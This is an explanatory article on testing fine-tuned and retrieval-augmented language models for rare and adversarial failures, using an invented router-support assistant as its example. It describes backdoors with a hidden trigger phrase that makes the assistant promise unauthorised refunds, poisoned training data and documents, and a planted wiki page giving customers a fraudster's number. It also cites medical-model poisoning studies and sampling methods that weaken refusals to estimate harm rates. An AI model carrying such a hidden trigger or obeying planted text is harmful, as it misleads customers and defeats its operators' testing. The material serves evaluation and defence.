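# Testing fine-tuned and retrieval-augmented language models for rare and adversarial failures

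## How fine-tuned and retrieval-augmented models are tested, and what can go wrong in them

Most organisations that use a large language model adapt one that somebody else has built, by training it a little further, connecting it to their own documents, or both. Before release, they test the result on a sample of questions with known answers. A system can do well on that sample and still fail badly on a few inputs, such as an unusual request, a message that contains a hidden signal, or a question whose answer comes from a document that somebody planted. Finding such failures requires different test sets and scoring methods from those used to measure everyday quality.

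The example throughout is an invented company that sells home internet routers and runs a support assistant on its website. The company trained the assistant on 20,000 past support tickets, each containing a customer's message and a human agent's reply. The assistant answers new questions with the help of internal documents: manuals, warranty terms, the returns policy, and notes on known faults.

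### Fine-tuning, and who supplies the data and the weights

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines fine-tuning as adapting an already trained model to a particular task or domain by training it further on data for that task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes this work, which is the standard taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition is the latest final version. On November 9, 2026, NIST released a draft successor that focuses on attacks against AI agents, and it is taking comments until December 18 (NIST, 2026).

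For the router company, fine-tuning means going through the tickets again and again and shifting the weights slightly each time, so that the agent's actual reply becomes more probable given the customer's message. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, and the company ends up storing a complete second copy of the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids the copy. Much of a language model consists of matrices, large tables of numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left each original matrix W₀ as it was and trained only a correction to it:

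W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is much smaller than d or k. If W₀ has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, it holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 together hold about 98,000. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file they had to save for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

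That small file is a LoRA adapter. An operator can keep one base model in memory and swap adapters as needed, or permanently add the adapter's update, BA, to the base weights, W₀. The merged matrices have the same shape as the originals, so a tester who receives only the merged model cannot tell from the list of files that an adapter was merged.

*Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that a growing number of ready-made adapters are available on public sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai, so the router company might depend on several outsiders. A developer trained the base model, probably on text from across the internet. A stranger may have made the adapter that gives the replies their courteous tone. Customers wrote half of every training ticket, and some of the agents who wrote the other half were contractors. Vassilev and colleagues observe that in generative AI,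 different organisations often handle data collection, model training, deployment and application building. The company can inspect its own step much more closely than the earlier ones.

### One question through a retrieval system

The company's returns policy changes twice a year, and retraining the assistant each time would be wasteful. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) avoids this by fetching documents relevant to a question and having a model answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the method under that name, with Wikipedia as the document collection.

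Before any customer uses the system, software splits each document into short passages. Lewis and colleagues, for example, split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. An embedding model, separate from the model that writes the answers, turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. It is trained to give questions and the passages that answer them similar embeddings. An index stores the passages' embeddings.

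A customer then types, "How long do I have to send back a router I bought online?" The system computes an embedding q(x) for the question x and scores each passage z by the inner product d(z)·q(x), where d(z) is the passage's embedding. The inner product multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products. The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores, which is called top-k retrieval. Lewis and colleagues used 5 or 10 passages in training. With k set to 5, the assistant might receive the returns policy, two pages on shipping, the warranty terms and a note on wiping a router before returning it.

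Software next pastes the passages, the question and the company's standing instructions into one prompt, and the model writes its answer: thirty days from delivery. (Lewis and colleagues had the model work from each passage separately and combined the resulting probabilities. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the assembled prompt as a standard stage of the process.)

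When the company changes thirty days to forty-five in the policy document and updates the index, the next answer can change without any change to the model's weights. This is the main attraction of RAG, but it also lets anyone who can edit the documents change the answers. A second risk comes from putting retrieved passages and instructions in a single prompt. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence in a retrieved passage can work as a command.

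### The ordinary test

To learn whether the assistant is good enough, the company sets aside 1,000 more tickets from the same archive as a held-out test set and never trains on them. Researchers also hold out test data. For a task built on quiz clues, Lewis and colleagues used 100,000 examples for training, 14,000 for development and 27,000 for the final test. Researchers use the development data to choose settings, such as how many passages to retrieve, so that they don't tune the system to the test set.

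Testers need a rule for which answers count as correct. For question answering, Lewis and colleagues reported exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference answer. Support replies seldom match word for word, so the company would need a person or a second model to judge whether the assistant's reply means the same as the agent's. The final score is average accuracy, the share of all test questions answered correctly, with each question counting equally.

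If the 1,000 tickets are a random sample from the same stream as next month's tickets, accuracy on them is a fair estimate of next month's accuracy. But rare requests are about as rare in the sample as in the stream, and the sample contains no requests that only an attacker would write. The test also covers only the documents as they were that day, and they may change within a week.

### Edge cases

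A customer bought a refurbished router. The returns policy allows thirty days, but its next paragraph limits refurbished units to fourteen. The software split the document between those two paragraphs. Retrieval fetched the first passage but missed the second, and the assistant promised the customer thirty days.

The question is an edge case, not an attack. Edge cases are legitimate inputs that are rare or unusual in form or content, and ordinary test sets barely cover them. Other customers might paste in a 3,000-line error log with their question in the middle, mix two languages in one sentence, or ask about a router that the company stopped selling a decade ago. The weakness can lie in the training tickets, the way documents are split, retrieval or the model itself. The people who built and supplied those parts are responsible, usually because they left something out.

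If four tickets in 10,000 concern refurbished returns, a held-out set of 1,000 will probably contain none. Rerunning the same set cannot add one, so the model does just as well on a retest. Other edge cases are missing because they are out-of-distribution, a term Vassilev and colleagues use for data collected at a different time than the training data, and possibly under different conditions. For example, questions about a router launched last week may be common from now on, but the test set has none because the company drew it last year.

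The NIST taxonomy is of little help with edge cases because it covers only attacks. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude design and implementation flaws that cause failures, such as inaccuracy, without an adversary.

### Backdoors in the weights

Now suppose that the assistant answers any ticket containing the phrase "blue heron invoice" by saying that the company has approved a full refund, however old the router, and answers every other ticket normally. The assistant has a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or some other property of the input. Microsoft, in an account of its research on finding backdoors, compares this to a learned conditional instruction to carry out a certain action when given a certain phrase. The idea goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017),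 which showed that someone entrusted with training an image classifier could make it perform well on the customer's own samples but misbehave on inputs chosen by the attacker.

A backdoor is a pattern in a model's weights, so it can exist even when the program that runs the model is clean. Conventional scanners look instead for malware, which is code hidden in the model's files that runs on the host computer.

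Vassilev and colleagues class backdoor attacks as a kind of poisoning, their term for an adversary's interference with a model during its training stage. In data poisoning, the adversary controls part of the training data and can, for instance, plant examples that pair the trigger with the desired reply. A contractor who writes replies to tickets at the router company could do this. In model poisoning, the adversary controls the model's parameters and changes them, as the publisher of a free adapter or the supplier of the base model could. The company should not count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from the base model, because Vassilev and colleagues warn that a backdoor in a pre-trained model can persist through later fine-tuning.

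A malicious customer controls less of each example, because customers write only the messages and agents write the replies. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks under this restriction clean-label attacks. These attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but they are closer to what a real outsider could do.

Ordinary tests can catch some poisoning. An attacker who only wants to ruin a model will lower its accuracy on all inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues note that standard performance measures usually reveal this. A backdoor changes the model's behavior only when the input contains a trigger. They write in their glossary that for an attack to be effective, "the trigger must be rare in the normal operating environment", or users would notice. The same rarity keeps the trigger out of the held-out set. None of the 1,000 tickets mentions a blue heron invoice, so the backdoored assistant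 can get the same average score as a clean one.

A trigger can be ordinary wording. Vassilev and colleagues describe text triggers at the level of characters, words and whole sentences, some designed to preserve the meaning of the message. They also describe targeted poisoning, which changes a model's output on a small number of chosen inputs. For example, an attacker might corrupt only the answer to one question about one router model, and a customer who asked that question in good faith would then set off the failure.

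### Poisoned knowledge in the documents

An attacker who cannot change the training data or the weights may still be able to change the documents that the model retrieves. For example, the attacker might add a page titled "Warranty claims: new procedure" to the company's internal wiki, with a fraudster's phone number on it. The software splits and indexes the page like any other. When a customer asks how to make a warranty claim, retrieval ranks the page near the top, and the assistant gives the customer the number.

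This is knowledge poisoning, the planting of false or manipulative documents in the collection that a RAG system searches. Xu and colleagues stress that the attacker need not touch the model or the prompt that the user sees. The planted text can affect one customer after another until somebody removes it. Vassilev and colleagues classify the technique as indirect prompt injection, a family of attacks that work through material the system takes in while running. These attacks require "resource control", meaning power over such material. An employee with editing rights has it, as does a supplier whose manuals the company imports automatically. Customers have it too if the company indexes its public forum.

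A planted page can do harm only if it ranks in the top k for the attacker's target question and the model then follows it over the genuine passages in the prompt. Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks on a few questions known in advance from attacks on a whole family of future questions about a product or topic. The attacker may want the model to give a false answer or to refuse to answer.

A retest on the held-out tickets can look normal even with the planted page in the live collection. The company may run the test on a copy of the documents saved before the page was planted. If it uses the live collection, most of the tickets have nothing to do with warranty claims, so the page never enters their top five results and their prompts stay the same. One or two tickets might retrieve the page and get a wrong answer, but the assistant normally gets several dozen wrong, so nobody is likely to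 investigate one or two more.

Whoever investigates a failure needs to know whether a backdoor or a poisoned document caused it, because the fixes differ. Deleting the wiki page and rebuilding the index removes the false telephone number. The refund phrase would remain because it is in the weights, so the company would have to replace or retrain the model or the adapter. Some attacks have features of both. Xu and colleagues list attacks that plant a backdoor in the embedding model's own weights, so that a trigger in the customer's question retrieves the attacker's passage. They also list poisoned documents that rank highly only when a question contains a certain signal. A tester could miss either kind of attack by examining the documents without the trigger, or the answering model without the documents.

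### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Measuring an attack that leaves ordinary answers intact requires two scores. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger or planted document. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, under a stated rule for what counts as success. The NIST glossary defines neither term. Both come from the research literature, where researchers disagree about what that rule should be.

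Suppose a tester at the router company knows the refund phrase. The tester adds it to each of 200 held-out tickets and counts the attack as successful whenever the reply promises a refund that the returns policy does not allow. If that happens 190 times, the ASR is 95%. On the 1,000 untouched tickets, the same assistant might have a clean accuracy of 92%, the same as the company measured before anybody tampered with it. To test for knowledge poisoning, the tester would plant a page in a copy of the document collection, ask questions that the page is meant to affect, and count the replies that repeat its false claim.

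ASR doesn't apply to edge cases because they involve no attacker. Instead, the tester has to collect enough tickets about refurbished routers to form a slice (a subset of test inputs that share a property) and report the accuracy on that slice separately.

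## Why a high average can hide a rare failure

A slice such as refurbished returns needs its own score because its tickets carry almost no weight in average accuracy. Let ε be the share of test inputs that belong to a failing kind, meaning a kind on which the assistant does badly. It might be tickets that contain a trigger, or tickets from a small group of customers whose dialect the assistant handles poorly. If the assistant correctly answers a fraction a₁ of those inputs and a fraction a₀ of all the others, its average accuracy is

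A = (1 − ε)a₀ + εa₁

Suppose one ticket in a thousand is of the failing kind (ε = 0.001), and the assistant gets all of those wrong (a₁ = 0) and 95% of the others right (a₀ = 0.95). Then its average accuracy is A = 0.999 × 0.95 = 0.94905, about 0.1 percentage points below its 95% accuracy on the other tickets. In general, the failures lower the average by ε(a₀ − a₁), which is at most ε.

Chance moves the score much more than that, because a different random sample of 1,000 tickets would be slightly easier or harder. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For answers marked right or wrong, it is √(A(1 − A)/n), where n is the number of questions. With A near 0.95 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.7 points, seven times the drop. The company would need more than 50,000 tickets to shrink the standard error to the size of the drop, and even then it could easily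 mistake chance variation for a real drop, or a real drop for chance variation.

Even a precise score would be ambiguous, because the company sees only A, not a₀. A score of 94.9% could equally come from an assistant that fails completely on one ticket in a thousand or from one that is a tenth of a point worse at everything.

### How many random questions it takes to meet the failure

The company could instead read the replies and look for the failure itself. This works only if the test set contains at least one input of the failing kind. A randomly drawn question is of some other kind with probability 1 − ε. If the draws are independent, the probability that all m questions are of some other kind is

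(1 − ε)^m

If a model fails on 0.1% of inputs (ε = 0.001), a test set of 1,000 independently drawn inputs (m = 1,000) has a 37% chance of containing no failing input.

To include at least one with probability 1 − η, the company needs (1 − ε)^m to be no larger than η. Taking logarithms gives m ≥ ln(η)/ln(1 − ε). For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so the number of questions needed is about

m ≈ ln(1/η)/ε

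If a failing kind makes up one input in a thousand (ε = 0.001), a test needs about 3,000 random questions to have a 95% probability of including at least one input of that kind, because η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3. A 99% probability requires about 4,600 questions. Halving ε doubles the number needed.

| Share of inputs of the failing kind | Chance that 1,000 random questions include none | Questions needed to include one with 95% probability |
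|---|---|---|
| 1% | less than 0.01% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 0.04% (refurbished returns) | 67% | 7,488 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 299,572 |

Published safety tests are often smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), written for APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, applies the same formula to eight of them. One is AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that try to draw harmful answers from a model. If a model's true rate of harmful answers were 1%, there would be a 0.5% chance that AdvBench drew none. That chance would rise to 59% at a true rate of 0.1% and to 95% at 0.01%.

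A test set can include an input that triggers a rare failure without anyone noticing the failure. At 95% accuracy, a set of 3,000 questions produces about 150 ordinary wrong answers and perhaps three serious ones. To find those three, someone has to read all the wrong answers or know in advance what to count, such as promises of refunds that the policy forbids. The test needs even more questions if the model fails on only some attempts at the same prompt.

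The formula also assumes that prompts are independent, but test authors often write a whole family of prompts from one template. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts count as about 880 independent ones. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide when the test finds no failures, but greater similarity between prompts certainly makes a model with the fault more likely to pass without a failure.

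### What zero failures establishes

Surgeons face the same problem when they report a new operation with no complications so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) describe a rule for this case, which they credit to Hanley. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n.

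The rule comes from solving the sample-size formula for the failure rate. At a failure rate of p, the probability that all m tests pass is (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/m. At any higher failure rate, all m tests would pass less than 5% of the time.

If the company reads 1,000 replies and finds no forbidden refund promise, it can put the rate of such promises below about 0.3%. The true rate could be zero, but it could also be 0.2%, since an assistant with that rate would pass the same test 13% of the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies such rates by the number of queries to get expected incidents. At 200,000 tickets a month, a rate of 0.3% means 600 forbidden promises a month, and an assistant that passes the test could still make nearly that many.

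Kaur recommends publishing this upper limit instead of just saying that testers saw no harmful outputs. For zero failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Testers can calculate it from only the number of prompts and the number of failures.

### Rare in the test set, or absent from it

All of these numbers hold only if the test questions come from the same stream as the questions users will ask the assistant. Questions about refurbished returns are rare but do appear in that stream, so a larger random sample will eventually include some, though finding them this way takes many test questions.

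The phrase "blue heron invoice" never occurs in the archive, so its ε in the test stream is zero. The probability of missing the backdoor, (1 − ε)^m, is therefore 1 no matter how many archived tickets the company tests. The 3/m rule still holds, but it bounds the failure rate only on tickets like those in the archive, and an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every message.

Ordinary customers' questions about a newly launched router are also missing from the test. Suppose they make up a fifth of next month's tickets and the assistant answers only 30% of them correctly. Accuracy in use is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82. A test on last year's tickets would still give 95%, and a larger test would only narrow the margin of error. Missing these questions is more dangerous than having a wide margin, because the added precision makes the wrong number look more trustworthy.

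NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation, distinguishes between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, which testers often report as a single quantity. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Adding more questions of the same kind improves the estimate of generalized accuracy, but that population does not include questions with a secret trigger or questions about a product that did not exist when the company assembled the test.

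Kaur argues mathematically that zero failures on a test place no upper limit on the failure rate in use, unless some assumption links the test inputs to the inputs in use. Failing inputs could be a vanishing share of the test inputs yet make up nearly all the inputs in use. Kaur also compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a scale based on shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. This shows only that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks against which to check this.

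A clean result looks the same whether the failing inputs are rare or absent, so the tester has to judge which is more likely from how the company gathered the questions. If they are absent, the tester must write or collect different kinds of inputs. However, researchers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors can escape any feasible amount of testing that uses only inputs and outputs.

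### Evidence from medical models

Two experiments on medical advice show how little a standard benchmark may detect. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tampered with the data for pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text, before any fine-tuning. They replaced a small share of the tokens (words and word fragments) in The Pile, a public dataset that many developers have used, with medical misinformation written by GPT-3.5. They trained models from scratch on the altered dataset, had them complete short phrases about medical subjects, and had people review the completions for harmful content.

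Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made harmful completions significantly more frequent. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes a 4.8% increase in harmful content after one million of 100 billion tokens were replaced with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, which cost US$5 to generate. According to TechSpot, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information when the same share of tokens was replaced.

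Alber and colleagues found that the corrupted models matched clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives the sizes of those tests, and some are small. One has 265 questions, so a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 3 points. A match on that test is weak evidence that two models are equally good. The largest medical set, MedMCQA, has 4,183 questions from medical entrance exams, but they cover more than 2,000 topics, so any one topic has little weight in the average.

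The failure was not especially rare. At an error rate of 7%, about 40 vaccine prompts would give a tester a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, though showing that a clean model makes fewer errors would take more prompts. The benchmarks missed the failure because their questions were multiple-choice and mostly about other topics.

The study concerns pretraining, which a company that adapts a finished model does not control, but it still matters to such a company because fine-tuning may not remove the effects of misinformation in the pretraining data. In an experiment described in the supplement, fine-tuning on 16,407 medical questions and answers did not significantly reduce the frequency of harmful completions from a model whose pretraining data contained more misinformation (0.1% of tokens).

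In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) poisoned the fine-tuning data. They used 1,000 hospital discharge notes for training and 200 for testing. For each note, they generated a normal and a malicious answer to each of three questions: whether the patient should have a Covid-19 vaccine, what drugs to prescribe, and what diagnostic tests to order. The malicious answers contained arguments against the vaccine, a dangerous combination of drugs, or orders for needless scans. They then fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 70B, on these answers.

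The researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on either entirely normal or entirely malicious answers, then ran three medical benchmarks on them to see whether an ordinary test would reveal the tampering. The table shows the benchmark results alongside the behaviour that the attack targeted.

| Poisoned task | Targeted behaviour, normal → malicious training | Change on MedQA | Change on MedMCQA | Change on PubMedQA |
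|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine advice | recommends the vaccine: 99.5% → 20.4% | −3.1 points | −3.7 | −2.0 |
| Prescribing | recommends the dangerous combination: 0.5% → 60.2% | −0.6 | −1.3 | −6.5 |
| Ordering tests | recommends an MRI scan: 45.5% → 97.0% | +1.3 | +0.3 | +2.7 |

Yang and colleagues describe the benchmark differences as negligible, which is true of most of them but not of two. The drops of 3.7 points on MedMCQA and 6.5 on PubMedQA are more than three times what chance would typically produce, given standard errors of about 0.7 points on each MedMCQA score and 1.5 on each PubMedQA score. A hospital would still have had trouble using these drops to detect the poisoning, because it would have only the poisoned model and no clean version to compare it with. The poisoned prescribing model scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, close to the 61.6% scored by a clean model trained to order tests.

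This attack has no secret trigger and affects an entire task. Anyone who asked the poisoned model about vaccines for ten of the discharge notes would very probably have seen the problem. Like the pretraining study, the attack shows a failure that is common in use but nearly absent from the test. It does not show how well a benchmark would detect a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase, which would presumably be harder to find.

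Newer models have superseded those in both studies, so the exact rates may not carry over. But among the models they tested, Yang and colleagues found the newer ones no more resistant than the older ones. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4, and Llama-3.3 70B did worse than the Llama-2 models. Han, Nebelung and colleagues had earlier reached a similar result by editing weights directly. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), they inserted false medical facts by changing about 1% of a model's weights, and the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how well it predicts text, stayed the same.

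Hospitals may have little more than an average score by which to judge a system. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that clinical validation and regulation rarely require tests of how well a system withstands attack.

### When the average is the right measure

Most customers send ordinary tickets, and average accuracy is a good measure of how well the assistant serves them. At 200,000 tickets a month, raising average accuracy from 95% to 96% would correct 2,000 replies a month, while eliminating a failure that affects one ticket in a thousand would correct at most 200.

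Averages also allow fair comparison, particularly when two systems answer the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two overall scores. Suppose one assistant scores 95% and another 92% on the same 1,000 tickets. If the company treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the 3-point difference is about 1.1 points. But many tickets are easy for both assistants or hard for both. If 40 tickets are answered correctly by only the better assistant and 10 by only the other, analysing the difference on each ticket reduces the standard error to 0.7 points, and the company can be much surer which to buy.

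Random tests are also good at catching common failures, so Kaur argues against dismissing benchmarks. About 300 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% or higher at the usual 95% standard, and seven of the eight test suites Kaur examined are at least that large.

Whether the rarer failures are worth looking for depends on what they cost. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of risk from safety engineering, in which the probability of a harmful event is multiplied by its expected severity. If the assistant sends one customer in a thousand a dead link, and each case takes $2 of an agent's time, the company loses $400 a month. Reading 3,000 replies to find the fault would probably cost more than that. If the assistant instead promises to refund a $150 router, the same failure rate costs the company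 $30,000 a month.

Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless leave their safety score out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it with other measures could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Their study covers faults in normal operation and excludes deliberate attacks, whose probability is much harder to estimate. The company can use last year's tickets to estimate how often customers will ask about refurbished routers, but how often somebody will type "blue heron invoice" depends on who knows the phrase and what a refund is worth to them.

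## Estimating how often a rare failure will occur

The company's test collects one answer to each ticket, but a language model's answers are partly random. The model writes one token at a time, and the software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. A message that got a correct answer in the test can therefore get a forbidden refund promise later.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. In a RAG system the prompt includes the retrieved passages, so editing a document can change this probability. If a prompt has elicitation probability p, the chance that at least one of k answers shows the behaviour is

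1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1 in 2,000, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 0.05% in one answer, 39% in 1,000 answers, and 99% in 10,000.

### One answer against ten thousand

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful output a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without the disguises attackers use to get round refusals. Each model answered every request once by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and then 10,000 times with random sampling. Another model, trained as a judge, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

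| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when each gave one greedy answer per request. With repeated sampling, Qwen at first gave harmful answers to more of the requests, but after about 1,000 answers per request, Llama did. Which model is safer therefore depends on how many times people will make the same request.

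The last column counts a request if even one of its 10,000 answers was judged harmful, so Llama's 74% is a share of requests, not of answers. This makes the column sensitive to mistakes by the judge, which Angell and colleagues acknowledge occur. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, those errors alone would put 63% of requests in the column. The actual error rate was probably much lower, since the judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B.

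Testers can also use a few attempts per request to predict how many requests would succeed at least once in many attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that the probability of success per attempt varies across harmful requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It fits the distribution's two parameters to the number of successes each request had in a few attempts. With parameters of 0.4 and 4, which the paper uses in a simulation, 9% of first attempts succeed, but 89% of requests succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. A few attempts per request cannot distinguish a probability of one in a million from zero, so predictions for requests that rarely succeed depend on the assumed distribution.

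### Importance sampling

Estimating a small probability by counting failures takes many answers. According to Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, a tester may need about a million answers for an event with a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The tester would expect only about ten failures among them.

Importance sampling needs fewer answers because it draws them from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration. To build such a model, Angell and colleagues averaged the original model's internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. The difference is a direction in the model's activity associated with refusing, and partly removing it while the model writes makes the model refuse less.

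The tester samples k answers, y₁ to y_k, from the altered model and judges each one, setting h(yᵢ) to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Both models can assign a probability to any given answer, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If P(yᵢ) is the answer's probability under the original model and Q(yᵢ) its probability under the altered one, the estimate of the elicitation probability is

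p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ)

Suppose the router assistant promises a forbidden refund in 1 of 10,000 answers to a certain ticket, and an altered version does so in 1 of 5. The tester draws 500 answers from the altered version, and 100 of them contain the promise. If each of those 100 answers is 2,000 times as probable under the altered version as under the original, the tester gives each a weight of 1/2,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. If the tester had drawn 500 answers from the original assistant instead, the chance of seeing no forbidden promise would have been 95%.

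In this example, the estimate has a standard error of about 9% of its value. Plain counting would need 1.25 million answers to match that, 2,500 times as many. The reduction is much smaller in practice because the weights vary from answer to answer. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

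The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every failing answer that the original can, but a single run can still be far off. Suppose half of the assistant's forbidden promises offer store credit instead of cash, and the altered version offers store credit in only 1 of 100,000 answers. In 500 draws, the tester will almost certainly see no such offer and will report half the true rate. About one run in 200 will include one, with a weight of 5, and that answer will raise the estimate to 100 times the true rate.

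Long answers make this worse. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain that an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so small differences accumulate. If the original model gives every token in a 500-token answer 1.01 times the probability that the altered model does, the answer's weight is about 145.

Altering the model more strongly produces more failures but also makes the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues limited this unevenness in two ways. They mixed some of the original model's token probabilities into the altered model's, so that every token the original could generate remained possible. They also used the altered model to generate only the beginning of each answer and the original to finish it, since tokens generated by the original do not change the weight. They chose the settings on a tenth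 of the requests and used them for the rest.

The researchers' check on their estimates is weakest for the rarest failures. They compared the estimates with failure counts from 10,000 plain samples, which contain only about one failure when the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and left out requests with no failures in those samples. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, far too low for 10,000 samples to confirm.

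Yang, Mittal and colleagues tested importance sampling on more than 300 events, such as the appearance of a particular token, whose probabilities they could establish independently. Some were as rare as one in a billion. They retrained the model's weights to make each event more likely, rather than steering the model's activity, and guided the training with a score that rises as the model gets closer to the event. They say this avoids the need for examples of the failure, which Angell and colleagues' method requires before it can estimate how rare the failure is. For token events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the retraining method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain counting, even including the computation used for training. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion weights, and a harmful answer is harder to define than the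 presence of a token.

Liu and colleagues estimate the failure rate without altering the model. Their method starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals to copy the partial answers that seem likely to fail and drop some of the others. It assigns each partial answer a share of the total probability. Suppose 4 of 100 partial answers have begun to discuss a refund. The method might continue 50 copies drawn from those 4, each with 0.04/50 = 0.0008 of the probability. If 5 of the copies end in a forbidden promise, the estimate is 5 × 0.0008 = 0.4%. Poor guesses about which partial answers are likely to fail make the estimate noisier but do not bias it.

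All three groups' methods require access to the model's weights or internal activity. The router company has this access if it runs an open model with its own adapter, but not if it rents a model through another company's interface.

### Forecasting from the ten riskiest prompts

An accurate estimate of how often one prompt elicits a harmful answer is a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewording. A company therefore needs to know how this probability varies across all the prompts it will receive, including many it has not tested.

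Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among n future prompts from a much smaller test set. They first convert each test prompt's elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p but spreads out the very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at the top end:

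log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives −(log n + b)/a, the score that one prompt in n should exceed. The tester then converts this score back to a probability.

Suppose the router company measures 900 tickets and finds that the fitted line rises by 0.5 each time n grows tenfold.

| One ticket in | Score on the line | Elicitation probability |
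|---|---|---|
| 90 | −2.2 | 0.012% |
| 900 | −1.7 | 0.42% |
| 9,000 | −1.2 | 3.6% |
| 90,000 | −0.7 | 13% |

The worst ticket in the test would fail about once in 240 attempts, but the company should expect one of the next 90,000 tickets to fail about once in eight attempts.

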